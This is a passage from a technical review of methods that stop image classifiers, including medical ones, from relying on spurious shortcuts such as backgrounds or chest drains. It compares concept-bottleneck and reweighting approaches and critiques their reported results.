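Deleting concepts can also lower accuracy sharply. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* repeats the test with known shortcuts, using linear models restricted to about ten concepts per class. Average accuracy over six scenarios fell from 85.0% to 78.1%. In the worst case, beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in the test set, and deleting "cat" lowered accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%. Before the deletion, the model recognised most of these beds even without a cat present, perhaps because a dog also raises the "cat" score when the other classes are aeroplanes, cars, cows and keyboards.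 With so few concepts, deleting "cat" left little evidence for "bed".

### ProtoPDebug

In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) combined deletion with retraining. Their method, ProtoPDebug, corrects networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with patches stored from the training set. A person marks patches that show something irrelevant, and a *forgetting loss* penalises the network for storing anything similar. The person can also mark good patches for the network to keep.

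In a later version of the paper, laypeople recruited online judged patches for five bird species with strongly misleading backgrounds. Ten people took part in each round and only had to say whether a patch showed part of the bird or just background. They agreed 96% of the time and took about six seconds per image. After the first correction, the network avoided most of the marked backgrounds but began to use another one, the sea. After two rounds of correction, the judges accepted every patch. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69.

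In a second test, on COVID-19 in chest X-rays, members of the research team judged the patches themselves. Correcting the network raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from collections not used in training. This test set contains 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so always answering "COVID-19" would give an F1 score of 0.51 for that class, or 0.26 averaged over both classes. If the reported figure is for the COVID-19 class alone, the corrected network barely beats that rule. If it is the average, the original network was no better than the rule and the correction helped considerably.

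### How CBDebug turns deleted concepts into image weights

Enouen and Galhotra developed CBDebug, short for Concept Bottleneck Debugger, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It uses the deleted concepts to estimate which training images contain the shortcut. After the judge has marked the unwanted concepts, the method proceeds in four steps:

1. The original model computes a score for each unwanted concept in every training image. These scores, written $v_i$ for image $i$, take the place of hand-made shortcut labels.
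2. *Permutation weighting* gives more weight to images whose combination of class and concept scores is rare.
3. Images with low weights, which are mostly aligned, are likely to receive an added picture of an unwanted concept. Their labels stay the same.
4. The model trains again on the weighted and altered images.

For the second step, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which the class labels $y_i$ are randomly shuffled, so that they no longer have any link to the concept scores. It then trains a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and scores from real ones. If $\eta(y_i,v_i)$ is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the weight of image $i$ is

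$$u_i=\frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}$$

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, and 45 of each have the typical background. Shuffling the labels leaves about 25 images in each of the four groups. A waterbird on land is then five times as common in the shuffled data as in the real data, so a perfect classifier gives $\eta=25/30$ and a weight of 5. For a waterbird on water, $\eta=25/70$ and the weight is about 0.56. After weighting, each group counts as 25 images, so the background no longer predicts the label.

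This works less well in practice because the concept scores only approximate the background. The table gives the weights from one user's session on Waterbirds beside those the formula would give if the scores identified the background perfectly.

| Group | Training images | Weight with perfect scores | Average weight in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
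| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The session's weights gave the rare groups only about half the weight they needed. Before weighting, 5% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Weighting changed these shares to about 39% and 88%, so the background still predicted the label, though much less well.

CBDebug weakens the remaining link by adding pictures of unwanted concepts to images. The further an image's weight lies below the largest weight, the more likely CBDebug is to alter it. For PIP-Net, which uses image patches as concepts, CBDebug pastes in patches that the judge rejected. For a post-hoc CBM, it blends in a generated picture from DISC's concept bank, with the picture making up a quarter of the result. A waterbird on water might have bamboo added, while a waterbird on land would probably stay unchanged.

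### Six users

The six judges were computer science graduate students. Each reviewed four models, a PIP-Net and a post-hoc CBM for each of Waterbirds and MetaShift. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the six sessions except in the first row.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
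| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and plain retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Weights without added pictures | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in every column. The largest gain, 26 points, was for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, where results also varied most, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With six sessions, the standard error of the average is almost 7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Weights alone gave 55.6%, however, so we can't tell from this result whether the added pictures helped or harmed. Even the better of the two results is far below the 80% or more that Kim, Wang and Qiu's bottlenecks reached with labelled attributes in the training images.

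ProtoPDebug did no better than the original PIP-Net, perhaps partly because Bontempelli and colleagues designed it for a different patch-based network.

### Why deletion and plain retraining fail

Deletion leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including weights and thresholds that made sense only with the deleted concept. Suppose a classifier calls a bird a waterbird when

$$2\,c_{\text{water}}+0.5\,c_{\text{feet}}-1>0$$

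where $c_{\text{water}}$ is 1 if there is water and $c_{\text{feet}}$ is 1 if the bird has webbed feet. A waterbird on water scores 1.5. Once the developers delete water, even a bird with webbed feet scores only −0.5, so the classifier calls every bird a landbird. The feet would be enough to separate the classes if the constant were −0.25 instead of −1, but someone has to refit it.

The post-hoc CBMs used about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest the smaller number made the CBMs more sensitive to deletion, because when the shortcut dominates a small set of concepts, the model has little else to rely on. The remaining concepts may also contain some information about the deleted ones.

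Plain retraining can correct an outdated constant, but it uses the same images, in which the background still predicts the label. The concept bank also contains many near-synonyms, and users saw only the concepts the model was already using. The original Waterbirds model relied on "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds and on "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After deletion and plain retraining, its top concepts included "water" and "bamboo". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase", and it also indicates an indoor scene.

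A judge could keep deleting synonyms in further rounds, as in ProtoPDebug. CBDebug instead reduces the advantage of using any background concept, including those the judge never saw. Its top five concepts for each class on Waterbirds all described birds, such as "duck-like body" and "hawk-like body". Some, such as "orange eyes", are not obviously typical of waterbirds and may have been chosen because they fit this particular set of photographs.

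### A language model as judge

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the users with GPT-3.5-turbo. They gave the model the task, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds, and had it classify each concept as spurious or not. The instructions defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label because of bias in the dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo deleted more concepts on average than the students did.

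CBDebug reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift when it used the language model's judgements. With the students' judgements, it reached 51.9% and 89.3%, so neither kind of judge was clearly better.

Automatic judgements made it easy to add two datasets, CelebA and the collection of skin-lesion photographs with seven known artefacts. The table gives accuracy for CelebA and AUROC (chance is 50) for the skin lesions.

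| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Skin lesions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post-hoc CBM | 76.2% | 8.7% | 39.3 |
| Deletion only | 19.9% | 6.5% | 41.7 |
| Deletion and plain retraining | 79.9% | 22.2% | 37.7 |
| Weights without added pictures | 73.9% | 53.3% | 52.6 |
| Added pictures without weights | 71.5% | 38.9% | 18.6 |
| CBDebug | 68.7% | 51.3% | 58.0 |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by almost 43 points while average accuracy fell by 7.5. Using the weights alone gave better results on both measures, so the added pictures do not seem to have helped there. Deletion reduced average accuracy to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two hair colours. The edited model probably labelled most people blond, the rarer class, an error of the kind an outdated constant causes.

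CBDebug raised the AUROC on skin lesions from 39.3 to 58.0, a large improvement from a very low starting point. An AUROC of 39.3 means that the original model tended to rank benign lesions above malignant ones, as a model would if it followed artefacts whose link to the diagnosis had reversed. The new score is only slightly above chance, and its standard deviation over three training runs is 11.6. The standard error is therefore nearly 7 points, so the true average could easily be 50, and such a classifier would be of no use to a dermatologist. Adding pictures without weights made the result much worse. Enouen and Galhotra altered fewer images on this dataset because generated pictures look so unlike medical photographs.

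### Comparison with methods that need no judge

In an appendix, Enouen and Galhotra compare CBDebug with Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, which both look for conflicting images automatically. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to images that are difficult for the biased network. The paper uses all three methods to correct a PIP-Net and reports worst-group accuracy.

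| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original PIP-Net | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.4% | 56.0% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Enouen and Galhotra conclude that CBDebug can outperform methods of this kind. CBDebug's four-point advantage over Learning from Failure on Waterbirds is modest, given its standard deviation of 4.3 points there. The difference on MetaShift is too small to matter.

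The researchers tuned both competitors on average validation accuracy to avoid using group labels. This is fair given CBDebug's purpose, but it puts Just Train Twice at a disadvantage because that method normally uses group labels for tuning. The appendix doesn't include group DRO. Computing CBDebug's weights from the true background labels would show how much accuracy it loses by estimating the background from concept scores.

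### Coloured patches on skin images

A judge can only reject concepts that appear on the list. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, therefore train a vision-language model to propose concepts from unlabelled images. The model writes 16 descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores how well each one fits that image compared with others. With $t_c$ for the embedding of description $c$, $v_x$ for that of image $x$, and $\tau$ a constant, the score is

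$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{\exp(t_c^\top v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c^\top v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over a batch of images that includes $x$. "A skin lesion" fits every image in a dermatology collection and scores poorly, while "green circular patch" scores well if only some images show one. Further training then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like those with high scores.

Xiang and colleagues trained the model on nature photographs and applied it to 29,967 skin images. In these images, coloured calibration patches appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to use the patches to predict "benign". The model received no information about the patches, but the concepts it proposed included "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture".

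The researchers then removed 6,463 training images that scored high on such concepts and retrained a linear classifier. To measure its reliance on the shortcut, they inserted patches into malignant test images that it had classified correctly. The patches caused the classifier to misclassify 74.9% of these images before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards.

Xiang and colleagues ranked groups of similar concepts by how well they identified images from SONIC, a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches, and used the top ten for filtering. No person or language model chose these concepts. The ranking requires labels showing which collection each image came from, and anyone with those labels could remove the SONIC images directly. The experiment shows that the model can describe an unexpected artefact in words, but a person or language model judging the concepts would still have to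 notice it among many others.

The remaining error rate of almost 60% is also high. The filter found 83.4% of the patch images, and 95.5% of the images it removed had a patch. This implies that about 1,200 patch images stayed in the training set, which may have been enough to preserve the shortcut. Some of the improvement may also come from a change in class balance. The filter removed thousands of images, most of them benign, so malignant lesions became more common in training, and this alone could make the classifier predict "benign" less often. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would test this explanation.

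### How much depends on the judge

The students who reviewed CBDebug's models agreed more often about image patches than about concepts given as text. Their average agreement on patches was 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift, compared with 51.4% and 44.8% on text concepts. If these figures are the share of matching decisions to keep or delete a concept, agreement on text concepts was close to the 50% expected from two people choosing at random. CBDebug still improved the post-hoc CBMs, perhaps because it can estimate the background from almost any small set of the background concepts.

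A control that selects concepts at random would show whether the choice of concepts matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues included one, and their volunteers clearly outperformed it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a similar control for a method in which a person accepts or rejects altered images. A "random teacher" makes these decisions by chance, which separates the effect of the feedback from that of the additional images. CBDebug's comparisons include no such control, so the weighting and added images could account for part of its gain even if the concepts were poorly chosen.

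The students also had considerable help from the instructions, which explained shortcut learning with the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them, and said that the researchers had added possibly spurious concepts to the list. The researchers had also added descriptions of birds as good alternatives, because the concept bank otherwise contained little to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In a new application, someone would have to supply such concepts before a judge could usefully delete anything.

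Backgrounds are an easy case because almost anyone can tell a lake from a bird. GPT-3.5-turbo did about as well as the students, which suggests that the decisions required little expertise. For the skin lesions, its list combined textures from DISC's bank, such as "bubbly", with eight clinical features, such as "blue-white veil". No dermatologist checked the decisions. Someone with medical knowledge might know that a texture is a real sign of disease, or that a clinical-sounding concept is unreliable in a particular collection.

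CBDebug also requires one decision for the whole task, whereas ProtoPDebug lets a judge reject a patch for one class and allow it for another. Snow, for example, is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf but may be good evidence that a photograph was taken in winter.

Even a careful judge may have trouble when a concept's name doesn't describe what the model detects. After CBDebug retrained the CelebA model, the model's five most important concepts for dark hair were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". The "granite" concept may respond to dark areas, including hair, or to something in the background, and a judge can't tell which from the name alone.

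## Medical images with a planted or strengthened shortcut

Some researchers use real medical images but control the shortcut, a design that falls between generated pictures and tests at new hospitals. They may plant an artefact, such as a marker on a retinal photograph, or strengthen an existing correlation by selecting cases, for example by training only on men with one lung disease and women with another. Either way, they know what the shortcut is and can reverse its link to the label in the test set.

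Planting an artefact leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. Selecting scans so that an existing feature coincides with a disease gives a more realistic shortcut, but usually changes more than that feature. For example, patients who are X-rayed lying down are often too ill to stand, so a dataset that pairs one disease with lying down also pairs it with severe illness. A test set that reverses the link between disease and position also reverses the link between disease and severity.

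Researchers usually make the correlation very strong, between 90% and 100%. Müller and Berens defend this choice by citing a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive images came from one source and the negative images came from other hospitals and years.

### Known concepts and a remainder

*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) proposed combining known medical concepts with whatever else is useful in the image. In its example, a network grades arthritis in knee X-rays, and patients with mobility problems are more likely to have been X-rayed with a mobile scanner. A plain bottleneck model would use only known signs, such as bone spurs, but doctors don't know every sign. Wang and colleagues say that most clinicians asked to list signs of the lung disease COPD would omit a deformed windpipe, which an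 earlier network had identified as relevant.

Wang and colleagues describe two models. CCM RES trains a bottleneck model and then fits a second network to what the bottleneck left unexplained. CCM EYE uses known concepts and other features together, with the EYE penalty that Hong and colleagues later analysed. Wang and colleagues set the penalty to the largest strength at which validation accuracy is not statistically worse than an ordinary network's, so they don't need conflicting images for tuning.

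Both models assume that changing the shortcut would leave the known concepts unchanged, and that the shortcut adds no information about the label once those concepts are known. The second assumption is strong, and it fails if the shortcut also correlates with unmeasured causes in a way the known concepts don't account for. Hong and colleagues found that EYE could increase reliance on the shortcut in this situation. Wang and colleagues report that their models reduced shortcut learning on two real datasets and could help even when the assumptions did not hold.

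CCM RES has nearly the same design as the hybrid post-hoc CBM, and a short calculation shows when such a design fails. Suppose the shortcut $S$ equals the label $Y$ in every training image. The concept part can at best predict $E[Y\mid C]$, the average label given the concepts $C$. The remainder then has a covariance with the shortcut of

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y-E[Y\mid C],\,S\big)=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid C)\big]$$

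The right-hand side is the variation in the label that the concepts don't explain. It is zero only if the concepts determine the label, which medical concept lists rarely do. When it is above zero, the second predictor can lower its error by using the shortcut.

### Concepts from GPT-4

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-4 which visible signs distinguish the diseases. They then used BioViL, a vision-language model for medical images, to score how well each sign matches each part of an X-ray. They averaged each sign's scores over the image to get a concept score, and used a linear layer to predict the disease from the concept scores, without the second predictor.

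Four datasets were built with strong shortcuts. In the first, all the training images of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) come from men, and all those of fluid around the lungs come from women. In the second, the normal training X-rays come from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over. The test sets for these two datasets completely reverse the links. In the third, the age link holds for only 90% of the images. The fourth combines COVID-19 and pneumonia images from several sources, and its pneumonia images for training and testing come from different medical systems. The table gives test accuracy.

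| Method | Sex | Age, 100% | Age, 90% | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.7% | 3.3% | 13.8% | 51.7% |
| Fish | 21.7% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 52.2% |
| LISA | 23.0% | 2.3% | 14.2% | 51.3% |
| Linear classifier on BioViL features | 71.6% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 51.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a residual predictor | 77.4% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 78.9% | 32.9% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
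| GPT-4 concepts | 79.6% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 62.4% |

Fish and LISA are corrective methods that do not use concepts. Fish favours weight changes that help in several environments at once, and LISA trains on blends of images.

How much the concepts contribute depends on the shortcut. When the shortcut was sex, the GPT-4 model beat ordinary training by 58 points, but a linear classifier on BioViL's raw features achieved 50 points of that gain. When the shortcut was age, most of the gain came from the concepts, but the resulting 50.7% is still no better than guessing if the two classes are equally common. The post-hoc CBM with a residual predictor did only slightly better than the raw features on the age datasets, as expected from the calculation above.

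Using concepts reduced performance little, if at all, on ordinary data. On four standard X-ray datasets, the GPT-4 model scored between 0.4 points lower and 1.8 points higher than a classifier that used BioViL's features.

### KnoBo

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, drew their concepts from medical literature. Their model, KnoBo, is built in three steps:

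1. GPT-4 reads passages retrieved from 5.5 million PubMed articles and turns them into yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether a lung shows "ground-glass opacity". The final list has 150 questions for chest X-rays and another 150 for skin lesions.
2. A second language model reads up to 2,000 clinical reports per question and decides whether each report implies a yes. These answers serve as labels for training a concept detector on the matching images. The X-ray reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a separate hospital collection. No comparable reports exist for skin lesions, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote descriptions instead.
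3. A linear layer predicts the disease from the concept scores. An added loss keeps its weights close to the signs that a language model considers medically plausible.

With $w_{yc}$ for the weight of concept $c$ in class $y$, $p_{yc}$ for the expected sign ($+1$ or $-1$), $N$ classes and $K$ concepts, the added loss is

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{y,c}\big|\tanh(w_{yc})-p_{yc}\big|$$

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on 20 datasets, ten of them confounded. In each confounded dataset, every class appears with only one value of the shortcut in training and with the other value in the reversed test set. The shortcuts include sex, age, race, skin colour and hospital. The other ten datasets use ordinary random splits.

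| Method | X-rays, aligned | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, aligned | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network (ViT-L/14) | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| Concept training without a bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
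| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 32.4% on confounded datasets. This is the mean of KnoBo's gains over the fine-tuned network on reversed images, which are 41.8 percentage points for X-rays and 22.9 for skin lesions. KnoBo's mean gain over a linear classifier on frozen features is about 23 points.

On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo was 2.9 points better than the fine-tuned network and 0.7 points worse than the linear classifier. On ordinary skin images, it was 6.2 points worse than the fine-tuned network and 4.7 points worse than the linear classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse results on skin images to the smaller and less reliable set of image descriptions.

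The fourth row of the table helps separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the concept labels. The researchers fine-tuned an image network on the same concept labels but fitted the disease classifier to its ordinary features. This raised accuracy on reversed X-rays from 30.7% to 55.1%, most of the way to KnoBo's 58.8%. The bottleneck accounted for more of the gain on skin lesions, and it also preserved accuracy on ordinary X-rays much better.

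The concept labels probably help because they come from images outside the confounded training set. In MIMIC-CXR, men and women can both have fluid around the lungs, so a detector for that sign is less likely to respond to sex. The hybrid post-hoc CBM used the same questions but did no better than the linear classifier. It scored the concepts by their similarity to the image in a vision-language model instead of training detectors, and its residual predictor could use the shortcut directly.

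Using medical literature made little difference in these tests. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without documents, the average over confounded and ordinary data fell from 73.7% to 72.9% for X-rays and from 78.2% to 77.7% for skin lesions. Replacing the trained detectors with similarity scores lowered the averages to 69.9% and 73.4%.

KnoBo's accuracy on reversed images also varied widely by shortcut. It was 78.6% for sex and 79.0% for race, but 38.8% for age and 45.3% for the patient's position. The fine-tuned network scored about 3% on the age and position datasets, so KnoBo relied on the shortcut much less, but it still misclassified more than half of the reversed images in each.

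A concept list taken from medical texts can also contain the shortcut. Two medical students who reviewed samples from the lists marked some questions as irrelevant to diagnosis, including "Are skin lesions involving the face and scalp?" One of the confounded datasets links malignancy to whether the lesion is on the head or a limb, so a model that used this question there would be relying directly on the shortcut.

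### Markers on retinal photographs

KnoBo fixes its detectors before the classifier trains on the confounded data. LCRReg, which pulls a network's activations toward wanted concepts, trains the network itself on that data, and its settings mattered a great deal. Corbetta and colleagues tested it on APTOS, a collection of retinal photographs, where the task was to tell healthy eyes from eyes with diabetic retinopathy. They planted visual markers linked to the diagnosis at five strengths, from 0% to 100%, and switched the markers between the classes for the reversed test set.

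The wanted concept was the microaneurysm, an early sign of the disease. Its 128 pairs of example images used lesions pasted from a second dataset, FGADR, in which annotators had outlined the lesions pixel by pixel.

At first, LCRReg barely improved the network's robustness. The researchers had used an automatic search to choose the settings that worked best on validation images. These images had the same markers as the training images, so the search favoured networks that used the markers.

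The hybrid post-hoc CBM was the strongest single baseline under these tuned settings and remained accurate on reversed markers until the correlation reached 100%. This is consistent with its poor result in the KnoBo study, where every confounded training set had a 100% correlation. Its robustness at lower correlations probably did not come from the concepts, because a post-hoc CBM without the residual predictor did no better than guessing.

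Corbetta and colleagues then reused the settings that had worked on generated images, including a weight of 100 on the concept loss. With these settings, LCRReg clearly outperformed the baselines on reversed markers, and combining it with the hybrid model helped a little more. The researchers adopted these settings only after the tuned ones had failed, though they did not find them by searching on reversed retinal images. A developer whose only images were marked could not have known that the tuned settings were poor.

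Vectors from a linear classifier worked best for LCRReg here. Fel and colleagues had more success with the difference of means for the reliance penalty on Waterbirds. The two findings may be compatible, since LCRReg strengthens a wanted concept and the penalty suppresses an unwanted one.

Corbetta and colleagues also tried four other networks at a correlation of 100%. The table gives balanced accuracy first with ordinary training, then with LCRReg.

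| Network | Reversed markers | No markers | Markers as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8% → 31.5% | 75.3% → 80.1% | 99.7% → 99.5% |
| ResNet152 | 14.6% → 16.8% | 84.8% → 82.3% | 99.7% → 99.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.7% → 65.7% | 88.9% → 85.3% | 99.1% → 93.8% |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0% → 49.1% | 79.7% → 66.3% | 97.2% → 80.5% |

Only DenseNet121 did better than guessing on images with reversed markers. InceptionV3 gained the most, 31 points, but lost 13 points on images without markers, so LCRReg must have weakened useful features along with the marker.

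ResNet152 hardly changed. Corbetta and colleagues suggest that the method is not yet strong enough for larger networks. Size can't be the only reason, because InceptionV3 has about twice as many weights as ResNet18 and responded more strongly. Network structure may also matter. A ResNet adds the outputs of parallel branches, and in the experiments on generated images the concept loss acted on only one of them. If the researchers placed the loss the same way here, information about the marker could have passed through the other branch.

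According to the paper, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. This is surprising for InceptionV3, where the standard deviations are only about 4 and 6 points. The choice of test may explain it, because with five pairs of runs, the Wilcoxon test used elsewhere in the paper cannot give a two-sided $p$-value below 0.06, however large the difference.

### Chest drains

Many real shortcuts are by-products of treatment, unlike a marker, which has no medical meaning. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A network can therefore learn to recognise patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. It would then miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

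Fel and colleagues tested their reliance penalty on this shortcut with X-rays from CheXpert. They used 1,152 training images, each from a different patient, 576 with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. They trained only a linear readout on these images, on top of RAD-DINO, a frozen network that had been pre-trained on X-rays.

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same readout trained on balanced groups reached 56.0%, which served as the reference. The penalised direction was the difference of means computed from 600 other X-rays, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Penalties along this direction closed most of the gap to the reference, as did methods that remove the direction from the activations.

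In a second version, a language model had to find the shortcut. Fel and colleagues split RAD-DINO's activations into 12,288 components and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. For each component, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays with the most active areas highlighted, and it rated how likely the component was to be a spurious cue. It selected 24 components with a prompt that mentioned the drains. With a prompt that left out the drains but listed medical devices, image borders and text as examples of spurious cues, it selected 38, including some for ECG leads and text markers.

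The researchers used the selected components to score the 600 X-rays. Within each class, they paired the highest-scoring 40% with the lowest-scoring 40%, which gave 240 pairs. The first direction was the average difference within these pairs, and the others were the main ways in which the differences varied. For a linear readout, the simplest penalty sums the earlier $\lambda\langle w,v\rangle^2$ over all these directions.

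Some of these penalties matched or exceeded the balanced reference when they used several directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that one direction doesn't fully capture drains because they vary in side, course and position. Eight directions also worked better than one when the pairs came from human drain labels, so the improvement didn't require the language model.

Those labels also helped the language model somewhat, though indirectly. It never saw them, but the researchers had used them to balance the 600 X-rays. Without that balance, the resulting directions could have mixed the drain with the disease.

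Each test group contains only 25 patients, so a score of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points. Fel and colleagues also chose the penalty strength and the number of directions using validation groups of 25. The gain of roughly 20 points over ordinary training is probably real, but the differences between the penalties, or between the best penalty and the reference, could easily be due to chance. Even the reference is not much better than random guessing in its worst group, so a corrected classifier of this kind is far from usable.

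### Methods without concepts

Researchers have tested methods without concepts on similar shortcuts. The split networks in Müller and Berens's February 2026 benchmark, with one part $z_1$ of the last layer for the disease and another $z_2$ for the shortcut, minimise

$$L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the average error on the disease and shortcut labels, and $D$ measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent.

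The table compares versions of this penalty with ordinary training and with balancing. It reports AUROC on the reversed chest X-rays and retinal scans, where the shortcuts were sex and a planted filter, respectively.

| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46% | 74% |
| Balanced groups | 84% | 90% |
| Distance correlation | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation and balanced groups | 85% | 98% |
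| Mutual information | 85% | 97% |

On the X-rays, distance correlation barely helped until the researchers balanced the groups. A likely reason is that the disease and the shortcut have a correlation of 0.9 in the unbalanced training data. If each part of the layer predicts its own label well, the two parts must then be dependent, so penalizing their dependence works against accuracy. Balancing the groups removes this conflict. Mutual information, another measure of dependence, worked without balancing, so this explanation is incomplete. However, it took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for distance correlation on balanced groups.

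The retinal scans were the only images on which the combined method was clearly better than balancing alone, and its results there also varied much less between runs. Both methods require a shortcut label for every training image.

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, reduced this requirement to ten hand-labelled images per group. They average the activations of the labelled images for each shortcut value and give every other image the value of the nearest average. A small network then learns to adjust the activations of a frozen medical image network, so that images of the same class end up close together. For image $i$, the loss is

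$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k|}\sum_{p\in P_k}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_i,z_p\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\langle z_i,z_a\rangle/\tau)}$$

with all activations scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ a constant. The set $P_1$ contains images of the same patient and class with a different shortcut value, $P_2$ those with the same value, and $P_3$ images of the same class from other patients. Their weights $\alpha_k$ are 4, 2 and 1. The strongest pull is therefore between two X-rays of one patient who has a pneumothorax in both but a medical device in only one.

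Nadir and colleagues tested SpurCon on pneumothorax in CheXpert, with any medical device as the shortcut, and on skin cancer in the ISIC 2020 collection, with rulers as the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Underlying network | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | BiomedCLIP | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression with group weights | BiomedCLIP | 71.0% | 58.6% |
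| Just Train Twice | ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | ResNet-50 | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| SpurCon | BiomedCLIP | 73.0% | 65.0% |

SpurCon had the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but the methods in the third and fourth rows used a different network without medical pre-training. The fairest comparison is with the weighted logistic regression, which used the same network and the same estimated shortcut labels. On CheXpert, weighting accounted for 35 of the 37 points gained, and the new loss for the other two.

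The 0.0% on ISIC 2020 may have little to do with rulers. The unweighted classifier's average accuracy was 98.2%, equal to the share of benign images in the test set, so it probably classified almost every lesion as benign. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the classification threshold, was 86.3%, slightly above SpurCon's 84.8%. Much of SpurCon's apparent gain therefore comes from better handling of the rare malignant class. The smallest test group, malignant lesions with a ruler, has only 27 images.

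### Both families on the same data

Of these studies, only Yan and colleagues compare concept-based models with published corrective methods that use no concepts. On their X-rays, the model using GPT-4 concepts did much better than Fish and LISA, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. All the concept-based models used BioViL, while the ordinarily trained network, which did about as well as Fish and LISA, was trained end to end. When sex was the shortcut, BioViL's features alone added about 50 points. In the first two datasets, Fish and LISA were also trained without any conflicting images.

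Fel and colleagues provide a partial comparison with balanced training, which needs no concepts and uses the same frozen network. The best penalties performed about as well as balanced training. Corbetta and colleagues' baselines all use concepts, and Yang and colleagues' baselines include no method designed for group robustness. Neither Müller and Berens nor Nadir and colleagues tested a concept-based method.

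Scores from separate studies can't replace a direct comparison, even when the task looks the same. Fel and colleagues and Nadir and colleagues both studied pneumothorax in CheXpert, with worst-group accuracies of 33.3% and 35.6% before any correction. SpurCon then reached 73.0%, well above the reliance penalties, but Nadir and colleagues had more than 27,000 training images, including about 500 that their estimated labels marked as conflicting. Their negative class also contained only X-rays with no finding, which are probably easier to tell from a pneumothorax.

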